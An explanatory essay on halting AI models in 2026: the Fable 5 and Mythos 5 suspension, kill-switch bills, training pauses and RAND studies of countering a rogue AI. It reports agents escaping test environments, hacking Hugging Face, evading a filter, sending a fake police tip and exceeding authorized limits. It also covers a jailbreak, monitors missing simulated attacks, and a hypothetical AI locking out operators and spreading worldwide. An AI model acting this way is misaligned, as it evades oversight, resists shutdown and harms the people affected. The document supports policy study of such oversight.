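On 12 June 2026 the American company Anthropic switched off its two newest AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer. The US government had just ordered it to stop foreigners from using them. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after the government withdrew the order.

People can restart an AI service they halted by mistake, so a halt can be worth ordering on much weaker evidence than a pivotal act, which could not be undone. A halt still harms those who rely on the service.

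### What a halt stops, and what it leaves behind

Before a model can answer requests, a company loads the model's weights, the numbers that make up its file, onto computers in data centres. The company can halt the model in several ways, some more complete than others.

| Step | What stops | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking customers' access | Requests from outside | The company's own use of the model |
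| Cutting network links | Contact with outside machines | The program itself, and anything it has already started elsewhere |
| Stopping the computers | The program | Copies on other machines |

None of these steps deletes the weights, so the company can restart the model. It can also take milder steps, such as slowing the model down, removing one of its abilities or replacing it with an earlier version.

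Stopping a program does not undo what it has already done. FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026) describes an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) that sent a fake homicide tip to the Philadelphia police while Anthropic was testing it. Switching off the agent would not have withdrawn the tip. In a hypothetical case where an agent takes one action a second and its operators need ten minutes to notice a problem and stop it, they may have 600 actions to check and perhaps reverse. A sudden stop can also do damage, for example by leaving a company's records half moved from one system to another.

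The operators also have to notice that something is wrong. Anthropic has automated monitoring that can flag suspicious behaviour, delay risky actions and alert people. But Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that in a test with 40 specially designed simulated attacks, the monitoring did not catch half of them even once in ten trials, and caught only eight every time. These attacks may have been harder to spot than ordinary misbehaviour, but a rogue AI trying to stay hidden would be hard to spot too.

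### Why an order about foreigners shut out everyone

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organizations, for defending computer systems.

The order came in a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic would need a licence before it gave any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model in any country. It could face criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

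Anthropic suspended both models for everybody because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The suspension took effect within hours, but it went much further than the order required. A company that wants to halt a model for only some users needs to have already collected the information that distinguishes them.

According to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), new sessions in Anthropic's products switched to the user's default model or to Opus 4.8, an older model, but sessions already running on Fable 5 ended with an error, and other companies' programs that called Fable 5 stopped getting answers. Anthropic described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", which probably counts everyone who could have used it, since the model was three days old.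 If the halt had come a year after release, many more businesses would have built the model into their work, and the disruption would have been far greater.

The halt also took a tool away from people who protect computer systems. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss had weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. Britain's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, responded by talking about technological sovereignty and citing his government's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips. Halting a service that other governments use gives them a reason to want one that Washington can't switch off.

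### The stated reason, and how the suspension ended

The two sides gave different accounts of the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had shown the government a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. He compared the result to a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports this account and adds that the partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic.

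Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, said that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. In a later post, Anthropic acknowledged that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but said that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including some much weaker ones. Neither statement mentions the refusal that Sacks described.

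Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a congressional committee in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic says that researchers from that centre tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it is hard to see what evaluation could have justified such a broad order.

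On 26 June Lutnick let listed trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again, according to Mayer Brown (2026). On 30 June he wrote that neither model needed a licence any more. The standoff lasted 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so users got back a slightly less useful model.

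If Anthropic's tests are right, the halt did little to stop attackers, who could have used other models, while defenders lost access to Mythos 5. But on 12 June the government may not have known whether the technique would work for more dangerous tasks, and a brief halt was a way to find out without doing much harm.

The length of a halt greatly affects whether it is justified. Suppose each day of a halt does 1 unit of harm, and the halt would prevent a disaster that does 1,000 units if one was coming. A one-day halt is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 0.1%, but an 18-day halt needs a chance above 1.8%. Officials can therefore act on slight suspicion if they can settle the question quickly, and reproducing one reported jailbreak on other models should take less than 18 days.

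### Who may order a halt

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. According to Rozenshtein, this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Kessler said such letters do not require other departments' formal agreement.

The order's legal basis is doubtful. Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, including Russia and China, but applied the order to foreigners from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user who queries the model never receives the model itself, and that the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. The department could reply that a rival can train its own system on large numbers of the model's answers. Legion Legaltech, a company,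 sued on 23 June, a week before the order ended.

Members of Congress have since proposed clearer rules.

| Measure | Who can order a halt | On what ground | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter | Commerce Secretary | National security | Used in June 2026; legally doubtful |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A serious incident, as the bill defines it | In a House committee on 26 November |
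| AI Emergency Button Act | The company that developed the model | The company's own judgement | Senate fast-track blocked on 16 September |
| Oregon governor's order | Nobody yet | Officials are to consider switches for some systems the state buys | Issued on 23 September |

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the Kill Switch Act on 23 July. Two days earlier, the AI company OpenAI had disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

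Under the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), large AI companies would have to keep the ability to stop a model, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. The Secretary could order a halt after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- somebody or something sabotages an order to shut the system down;
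- the system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage;
- the system hides its abilities, intentions or actions from those monitoring it;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the weights and operating records, which would make it possible to restart the model and find out what went wrong. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the halt would continue in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't respond for five days, the request would count as denied, and the company could go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day.

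This clearly improves on the June letter, because the company would know the grounds for the order and how to contest it. But an order would not expire on a fixed date, and the bill only asks the Secretary to consider requiring a graduated system, in which officials slow or restrict a model before shutting it down and move dependent services to a backup.

The definitions leave gaps. Incidents during structured testing don't count, and the Hugging Face attack began in a test of an unreleased OpenAI model, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes. A model is also covered only if it cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this leaves out every model in the year of its release, including Fable 5 in June. To cover these cases, the Secretary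 would need to use the power to widen the definitions by rule.

Lieu hoped to get the bill passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027. If he fails, he will have to reintroduce it, but he will then be in the leadership of a Democratic majority, and Moran will co-chair a new cross-party group on AI safety (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

By contrast, Republican Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require an off switch in every advanced AI model sold in the United States but let the companies decide when to use it. This would prevent a government from using the switch against a company it dislikes. But a company loses money every hour its model is off, so it may wait too long to shut the model down.

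Kennedy tried to pass his bill by skipping the usual procedure, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul objected that the bill's open-ended requirement might apply to search engines and to software that checks prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul proposed that a committee study the dangers first, but Kennedy rejected this as another delay.

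### The case for a required switch, and the objections

Supporters of the Kill Switch Act argue that no law now guarantees that a company can turn off its most powerful model when something goes wrong. In a statement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, one supporter adds that companies that can stop their agents will be able to use them in riskier work and win more customers. That seems plausible, since a hospital has good reason to prefer a system somebody can stop. But if customers already want switches, companies have an incentive to build them without a law.

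The most practical objection to halting a model is that the services relying on it fail too. The June halt caused only mild disruption because Fable 5 was new and Anthropic had an older model ready. A hospital that has let its older system lapse would have no backup if the new one were halted. An order to stop a widely used model could also send all its customers to one rival at once, and the rival might not have enough computers to serve them.

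A switch could also attract attackers, since anyone who gained control of it could shut down a service that thousands of businesses rely on. The Kill Switch Act limits this danger by leaving each company in charge of its own shutdown controls rather than giving the government a single button for every system, as Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains. Companies could require two or three employees to approve a halt, though that would slow it down in an emergency.

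The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a hypothetical rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its operators. A switch that works through the same software would then be useless, so the operators would need one that the AI could not reach, such as a hand-operated breaker.

Adam Thierer, who studies technology policy at the R Street Institute, thinks a government switch is more likely to be misused than to stop an attack in progress. He also expects companies to meet the official standard and then stop trying to do better, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). The June order somewhat supports his fear of misuse. His concern about companies would apply to almost any safety rule, and it is a reason to write a demanding standard.

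A company also cannot shut down copies of its models on computers it doesn't control, including copies of models whose weights it has published for anyone to download. Publishing the weights is irreversible, so people have to settle any doubts about safety beforehand.

Bill Gates has said an off switch is "not enough" and wants continuous automated monitoring as well. The two work best together because monitoring finds the problem and the switch gives people time to deal with it.

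### Whether a pause stores up trouble

A pause in development is a halt on future systems. Lieu and Brett Guthrie, a Republican congressman, both support kill switches but say that slowing AI development is not an option. Guthrie's reason is that China would not stop, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*.

Another argument against a pause applies even if every country joins. Factories keep making chips during a pause and researchers keep having ideas, so the first system trained afterwards can use everything that has accumulated, which is called an overhang. Progress then comes in a single jump instead of in steps that would each have left time to notice problems.

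The size of the jump depends on what the pause covers. Suppose the largest training runs normally use four times as much computation each year (an invented figure), and better methods make each calculation three times as useful each year, roughly the rate in MIRI's draft treaty. Effective computation then grows 12-fold a year. The table shows a two-year pause in large training runs.

| Growth per year during the pause | Jump in the first run afterwards | Lasting delay |
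|---|---|---|
| Computation × 4, methods × 3 | 144 times | None |
| Computation × 2, methods × 1.5 | 9 times | About 1.1 years |
| No growth in either | None | 2 years |

The top row shows the critics' case. Two years later, developers train the same system they would have trained anyway, but nobody has seen the systems in between. That is probably too pessimistic, because companies have less reason to buy chips they cannot use for training, and researchers learn less when they can't test ideas at full scale. But chips are still useful for running existing models, so growth would not fall to zero unless governments also limited chips and research, as the MIRI draft does.

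Supporters of a pause can also reply that the jump is avoidable. Governments could let training resume in steps, for example by allowing each new run at most three times the effective computation of the last and requiring tests between runs. Engineers closed the Macondo well in stages for the same reason. A stepped restart works only while governments can enforce the limits, and companies with idle chips would press hard to skip steps.

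Even a pause that doesn't ultimately delay AI development gives people two extra years to study existing systems. Those years are very useful if researchers can learn to control powerful AI by working on weaker AI. If the important problems appear only in more powerful systems, the extra time is much less useful and the jump to them is more dangerous.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some of its own training in 2026, though for far shorter periods than such proposals would require. After the Hugging Face attack, it stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, a pause it announced on 18 August. This part was reinforcement learning, in which a system practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

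At the rates in the example above, a two-week pause would lead to a later jump of about 10%, which is too small to matter. OpenAI still began releasing its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. Outsiders cannot tell how much the pause delayed that model or made it safer, because nobody knows when OpenAI would otherwise have released it or what faults it would have had.

A broader pause followed in September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past a filter on 20 September and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools. AP instead linked the pause to OpenAI's agents probing US government websites during the summer.

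Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The pause may not have caused this, since the reported reason was that the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It could pause without anyone else's agreement, but it also decides when the safeguards are good enough, and it has the most to gain from an early restart.

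## Last-resort measures against an AI that has spread worldwide

A company can switch off an AI only on computers the company controls. If a rogue AI had copied itself onto machines in many countries, stopping it would require cruder measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three options for the United States acting alone and at short notice: nuclear explosions high above the ground to wreck electronics, a shutdown of the internet, and programs that would fight the AI on the machines it had taken over.

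Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, does not recommend any of them. He told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities", and in his paper he works out what would have to be true for each one to succeed.

### The emergency that the paper assumes

Vermeer assumes that the AI is running worldwide, or soon will be, and that the authorities have concluded it is about to cause a catastrophe. He also assumes that it could keep running without people to maintain its machines. No AI is known to have come close to this.

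He left out missile strikes on power stations because they would be hard to carry out worldwide. He also left out local steps, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI, although he thinks both probably belong in any overall plan.

The paper is exploratory and contains no experiments or simulations. Its estimate of how many nuclear explosions the first option would need comes from Vermeer's reading of a figure in a 2010 power grid study.

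### Nuclear explosions high above the ground

A nuclear explosion at high altitude gives off gamma rays that knock electrons out of air molecules. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, and together the electrons emit a radio pulse that lasts less than a millionth of a second. The pulse creates a voltage in any wire it reaches, and the voltage is higher in longer wires. At the usual benchmark for the strongest pulse, 50,000 volts per metre, even a one-centimetre antenna picks up 500 volts, which may be enough to destroy small components.

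One explosion could affect more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area would get less than half the pulse's peak strength. Only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland, would get more than three quarters of it. A bigger bomb would not help much, because the peak strength levels off. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would therefore take about 150 explosions. The military would have to space them out, because the air needs time to recover after each pulse, and nobody knows how long. The AI could use the intervals to move copies elsewhere.

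It is also unclear how much damage even the strongest pulse would do. A windowless building with metal walls reduces the field inside to about a tenth of its strength outside, and large data centres may have similar protection. Many modern devices also have some protection against static electricity. The pulse might therefore leave the AI's best computers working while damaging the power grid, whose long lines pick up a lot of energy. A power failure could still stop a data centre that had no generators of its own. Vermeer sees no practical way to find out without setting off a real pulse.

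Most people live in the tenth of the land that has the most computers, and the explosions would cut off the electricity and communications they needed to fight whatever remained of the AI. If the AI had shielded robots or could restore itself from backups, the explosions might hurt people more than they hurt the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate with their own weapons. The United States could try to warn them, but they would have to believe the warning, and it might have to pass through networks that the AI had compromised.

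Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable. He thinks that if the authorities knew where the AI was running, they would probably do better to cut the power to those data centres or that region.

### What the Starfish Prime test did in 1962

The best-known physical evidence comes from Starfish Prime, a test on 9 July 1962 in which the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton nuclear weapon 400 kilometres above Johnston Island in the Pacific.

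*United States High-Altitude Test Experiences* (Hoerlin, 1976), a review from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, describes the effects in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. Street lights went out on Oahu, and the pulse damaged parts of some radio receivers and probably disabled a microwave relay station on Kauai. But the rest of the telephone system had no trouble, and repairs to radios and televisions did not rise noticeably.

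This result is hard to apply to computers. John Malik, who wrote the review's chapter on electronics, expected the solid-state circuits that were replacing vacuum tubes to be more vulnerable, though Vermeer points out that many later devices have protections. The pulse on the ground reaches full strength when the explosion is below roughly 100 kilometres. Starfish Prime exploded much higher, so it affected a wider area more weakly than the explosions Vermeer considers.

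The damage in space came as a surprise. The Earth's magnetic field trapped electrons from the explosion in a belt around the planet, where they wore out satellites' solar panels and electronics. *Collateral Damage to Satellites from an EMP Attack* (Conrad, Gurtman and colleagues, 2010) counts 24 satellites that were in orbit at the time or went up in the following weeks, and reports that at least eight suffered damage. Telstar, which relayed television across the Atlantic, went up the day after the test. Its command system began to fail about a month later and stopped working for good in February 1963.

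The radiation also threatened astronauts. President Kennedy's administration postponed further high-altitude tests until after Walter Schirra's flight that autumn. An Air Force spokesman said afterwards that the remaining radiation would have killed Schirra if he had flown above 640 kilometres. About a tenth of the trapped electrons remained after a year, according to measurements that Hoerlin cites. National Geographic's *Why the US once set off a nuclear bomb in space* says that the belt lasted at least ten years.

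Explosions at lower altitudes would probably do less harm to satellites. A larger weapon, fired at 77 kilometres in a 1958 test called Teak, left a radiation belt that lasted only several days. But nobody has experience of 150 such explosions, and Conrad and colleagues think predictions of the trapped radiation could be wrong by a factor of ten to a hundred.

Explosions at Teak's height also have side effects that Vermeer does not discuss. Hoerlin reports that the danger of eye burns was severe in most of the lower tests, and that two servicemen suffered serious ones. Those tests were over a remote part of the ocean, but explosions against an AI would have to be over cities. Teak also disrupted radio over the Pacific for many days, and more badly than Starfish Prime did. People would turn to radio after an attack on the power grid and the telephone network.

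### Closing the internet

The aim of shutting down the internet would be to stop the AI from copying itself further and its existing copies from working together. No government can simply order this, because the internet has few central points and thousands of organizations run parts of it. Many are outside the United States, and Washington would need most of the important ones to act almost at once. Some services the internet depends on exist mainly for people's convenience, so a capable AI might manage without them.

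Vermeer thinks it would be physically impossible to disconnect the whole network in time to matter. More than 600 undersea cables are in use or planned, and traffic can also travel by satellite or over private lines. Disconnecting part of the network could slow the AI's communications and perhaps isolate some regions.

Shutting down the internet would slow everyone else as well as the AI. Banks, traffic control, emergency services, factories and armed forces all rely on it, and the harm would grow with every day it was down.

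Closing the internet would also leave the AI running on the machines it already occupied. People would have to find and remove those copies without using the internet to coordinate. Any copies they missed could start spreading again once the connections returned. Suppose a clean-up removed 99.99% of a million copies, leaving 100, and the number then doubled every hour. The AI would be back to a million copies after about 13 hours, unless people had first repaired the weaknesses that let it in.

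Shutting down the whole internet is not guaranteed to stop an AI that runs entirely on machines it has taken over, and some people overestimate what a shutdown would do. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today in September 2026 that it was the only way to guarantee that a kill switch worked. He was thinking of AI agents directed by a small program that calls a company's model over the network. If that company cut the program off, it could switch to another company's model, but shutting down the internet would stop the agent.

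### Programs released to starve the AI or hunt it

The third option is to fight the AI with other software, of which Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would multiply and use up computing power, leaving less for the AI. "Hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. He considers this option somewhat more promising than the other two, though nobody has shown that either kind of software would work.

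Both kinds would have to spread onto other people's machines, as Welchia did when it flooded the networks it was meant to repair. Digital vermin would be designed to slow down other people's computers, so hospitals and power companies would lose computing power along with the AI. Vermeer himself compares releasing them to introducing an invasive pest into an ecosystem. Queensland introduced cane toads and has never managed to remove them.

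The vermin would need to change themselves quickly enough to survive the AI's attempts to remove them. Ideally they would also have a built-in off switch so that people could get rid of them afterwards. But the AI might find the switch and use it first, and Vermeer suggests that people might decide to leave it out and worry about recovery later.

Even a built-in stop might not last in programs that keep changing. If the AI triggered it, every copy with a working stop would shut down, but any copy whose stop had been broken by a random change would survive and multiply. By the end of the crisis, people might be unable to halt the remaining copies. Resistance to a gene drive spreads through a population in much the same way.

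A hunter/killer AI would have to defeat a clever rogue AI while remaining under human control itself. Vermeer thinks these requirements may be incompatible, because the limits that keep the hunter obedient could also make it lose, and a hunter free enough to win might go rogue too.

The hunter's one advantage would be that its operators could give it entire data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power from scattered devices and fight their defences to keep it. Vermeer thinks this could make up for the limits on the hunter if an AI's abilities depend mostly on how much computing power it has. The advantage would be much smaller if the rogue AI had already taken over some large data centres.

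Vermeer suggests combining the three options. For example, the authorities could release hunting programs first, then shut down the internet, and use nuclear explosions only at the end. But the options can also interfere with each other. Hunting programs spread through the network, so shutting it down would stop them from spreading and might cut them off from the people directing them. The nuclear pulse could then destroy the machines they run on.

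### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Vermeer's paper starts after the authorities have worked out that an AI is to blame. In *Infinite Potential*, a report RAND published in October 2025, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues looked at what officials might do before that. They ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency four times over two months, starting in the spring of 2025, with a total of about 50 players. The players included current and former American officials as well as analysts, and each played a senior member of the National Security Council advising the president.

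Each run lasted two hours and had two turns. In the first, a cyberattack hits self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruption nationwide, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. The players do not know who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are still spreading and have begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

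The players wanted very different responses depending on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prepare to forestall further Chinese moves, for example around Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading |

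The United States could hardly mobilize against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time. If it mobilized first by mistake, it could also lose the chance to cooperate later, since a government that has just faced American mobilization is unlikely to share information about its networks.

The players were also more inclined to take aggressive and disruptive steps when they did not know whether more attacks were coming. This is understandable, but it means officials feel more pressure to take such steps when they have less information about the threat.

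They looked for "no-regret" options, steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of essential services and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Nuclear explosions and hunting programs do not qualify, because they make sense only against a rogue AI.

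Four runs of the game are too few to predict how a real government would behave. In one run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts, and the organizers made small changes to the scenario between runs. In the second turn, they also told the players who had attacked, while a real government might wait much longer to find out. But the main finding does not depend much on who was playing, because the responses conflict with one another.

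### Acting before the cause is clear

Whether officials should wait for an answer depends on how sure they already are and how much harm the delay would do. Suppose that only a rival state or a rogue AI could be responsible, and that the losses, in invented units, are these:

| Response | Loss if the state did it | Loss if a rogue AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilize against the state at once | 20 | 100 |
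| Cooperate with the state at once | 80 | 30 |
| Defend, find out who did it, then respond | 30 | 40 |

The last row assumes that the investigation always finds the answer and that the delay adds 10 to the loss. If the two causes are equally likely, the average loss is 60 for mobilizing, 55 for cooperating, and 35 for finding out first. Finding out first remains the best choice if the chance that the state is responsible is between about 17% and 86%.

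If a slower investigation added 40 to the loss instead of 10, finding out first would have an average loss of 65, and guessing would be better. That supports the players' wish for a team that could analyse an AI attack quickly. They noted that most of the experts needed work for private companies, so the government might have to arrange their help in advance.

### Whether to prepare such measures anyway

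Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools probably could not defeat a rogue AI that had spread worldwide. He argues that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis so that they could respond faster and less destructively. Since there may be no good remedy, he thinks it is imperative to prevent such a crisis.

There is a case for preparing even if the three measures might not work. The players in the exercise wanted lists of the most vulnerable infrastructure, ways to shut down particular systems without shutting down everything, and backup systems for finance, food and health care. Players in every run wanted to work with China against a rogue AI, and saw value in setting up a private channel for that purpose beforehand. Most of these preparations would also help in an ordinary cyberattack, and a government could abandon them later if they proved useless.

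*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that defences able to stop a superintelligence whenever it tried to do harm would also protect us from a hostile state or a single company using an obedient one to seize power. That is a strong reason to work on such defences, though it doesn't show whether they can succeed.

Other RAND researchers, including Frelinger and Mueller, favour resilience. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) wants resilience to be a core part of national AI strategy.

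Preparation also has risks. Players in two of the runs worried that putting remote shutdown switches in many everyday products would threaten security and civil rights, because hackers or an abusive government might use them. The case for early development is weakest for hunting programs, because their makers would have to build and test an AI that spreads by itself, and an escaped prototype could cause the kind of emergency it was designed to stop.

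The off switches that American lawmakers proposed in 2026 would work only if somebody used them before the AI spread. Vermeer told USA Today that a halt usually has to be quick and that whoever orders it needs to be fairly certain it is necessary. He thinks this is harder for a government official than for the company running the AI. But shutting down a data centre also stops the work of every other customer there, and they may leave or sue. Vermeer said that unless companies are liable for the damage when they fail to use the switch, it might never be rational for them to use it.
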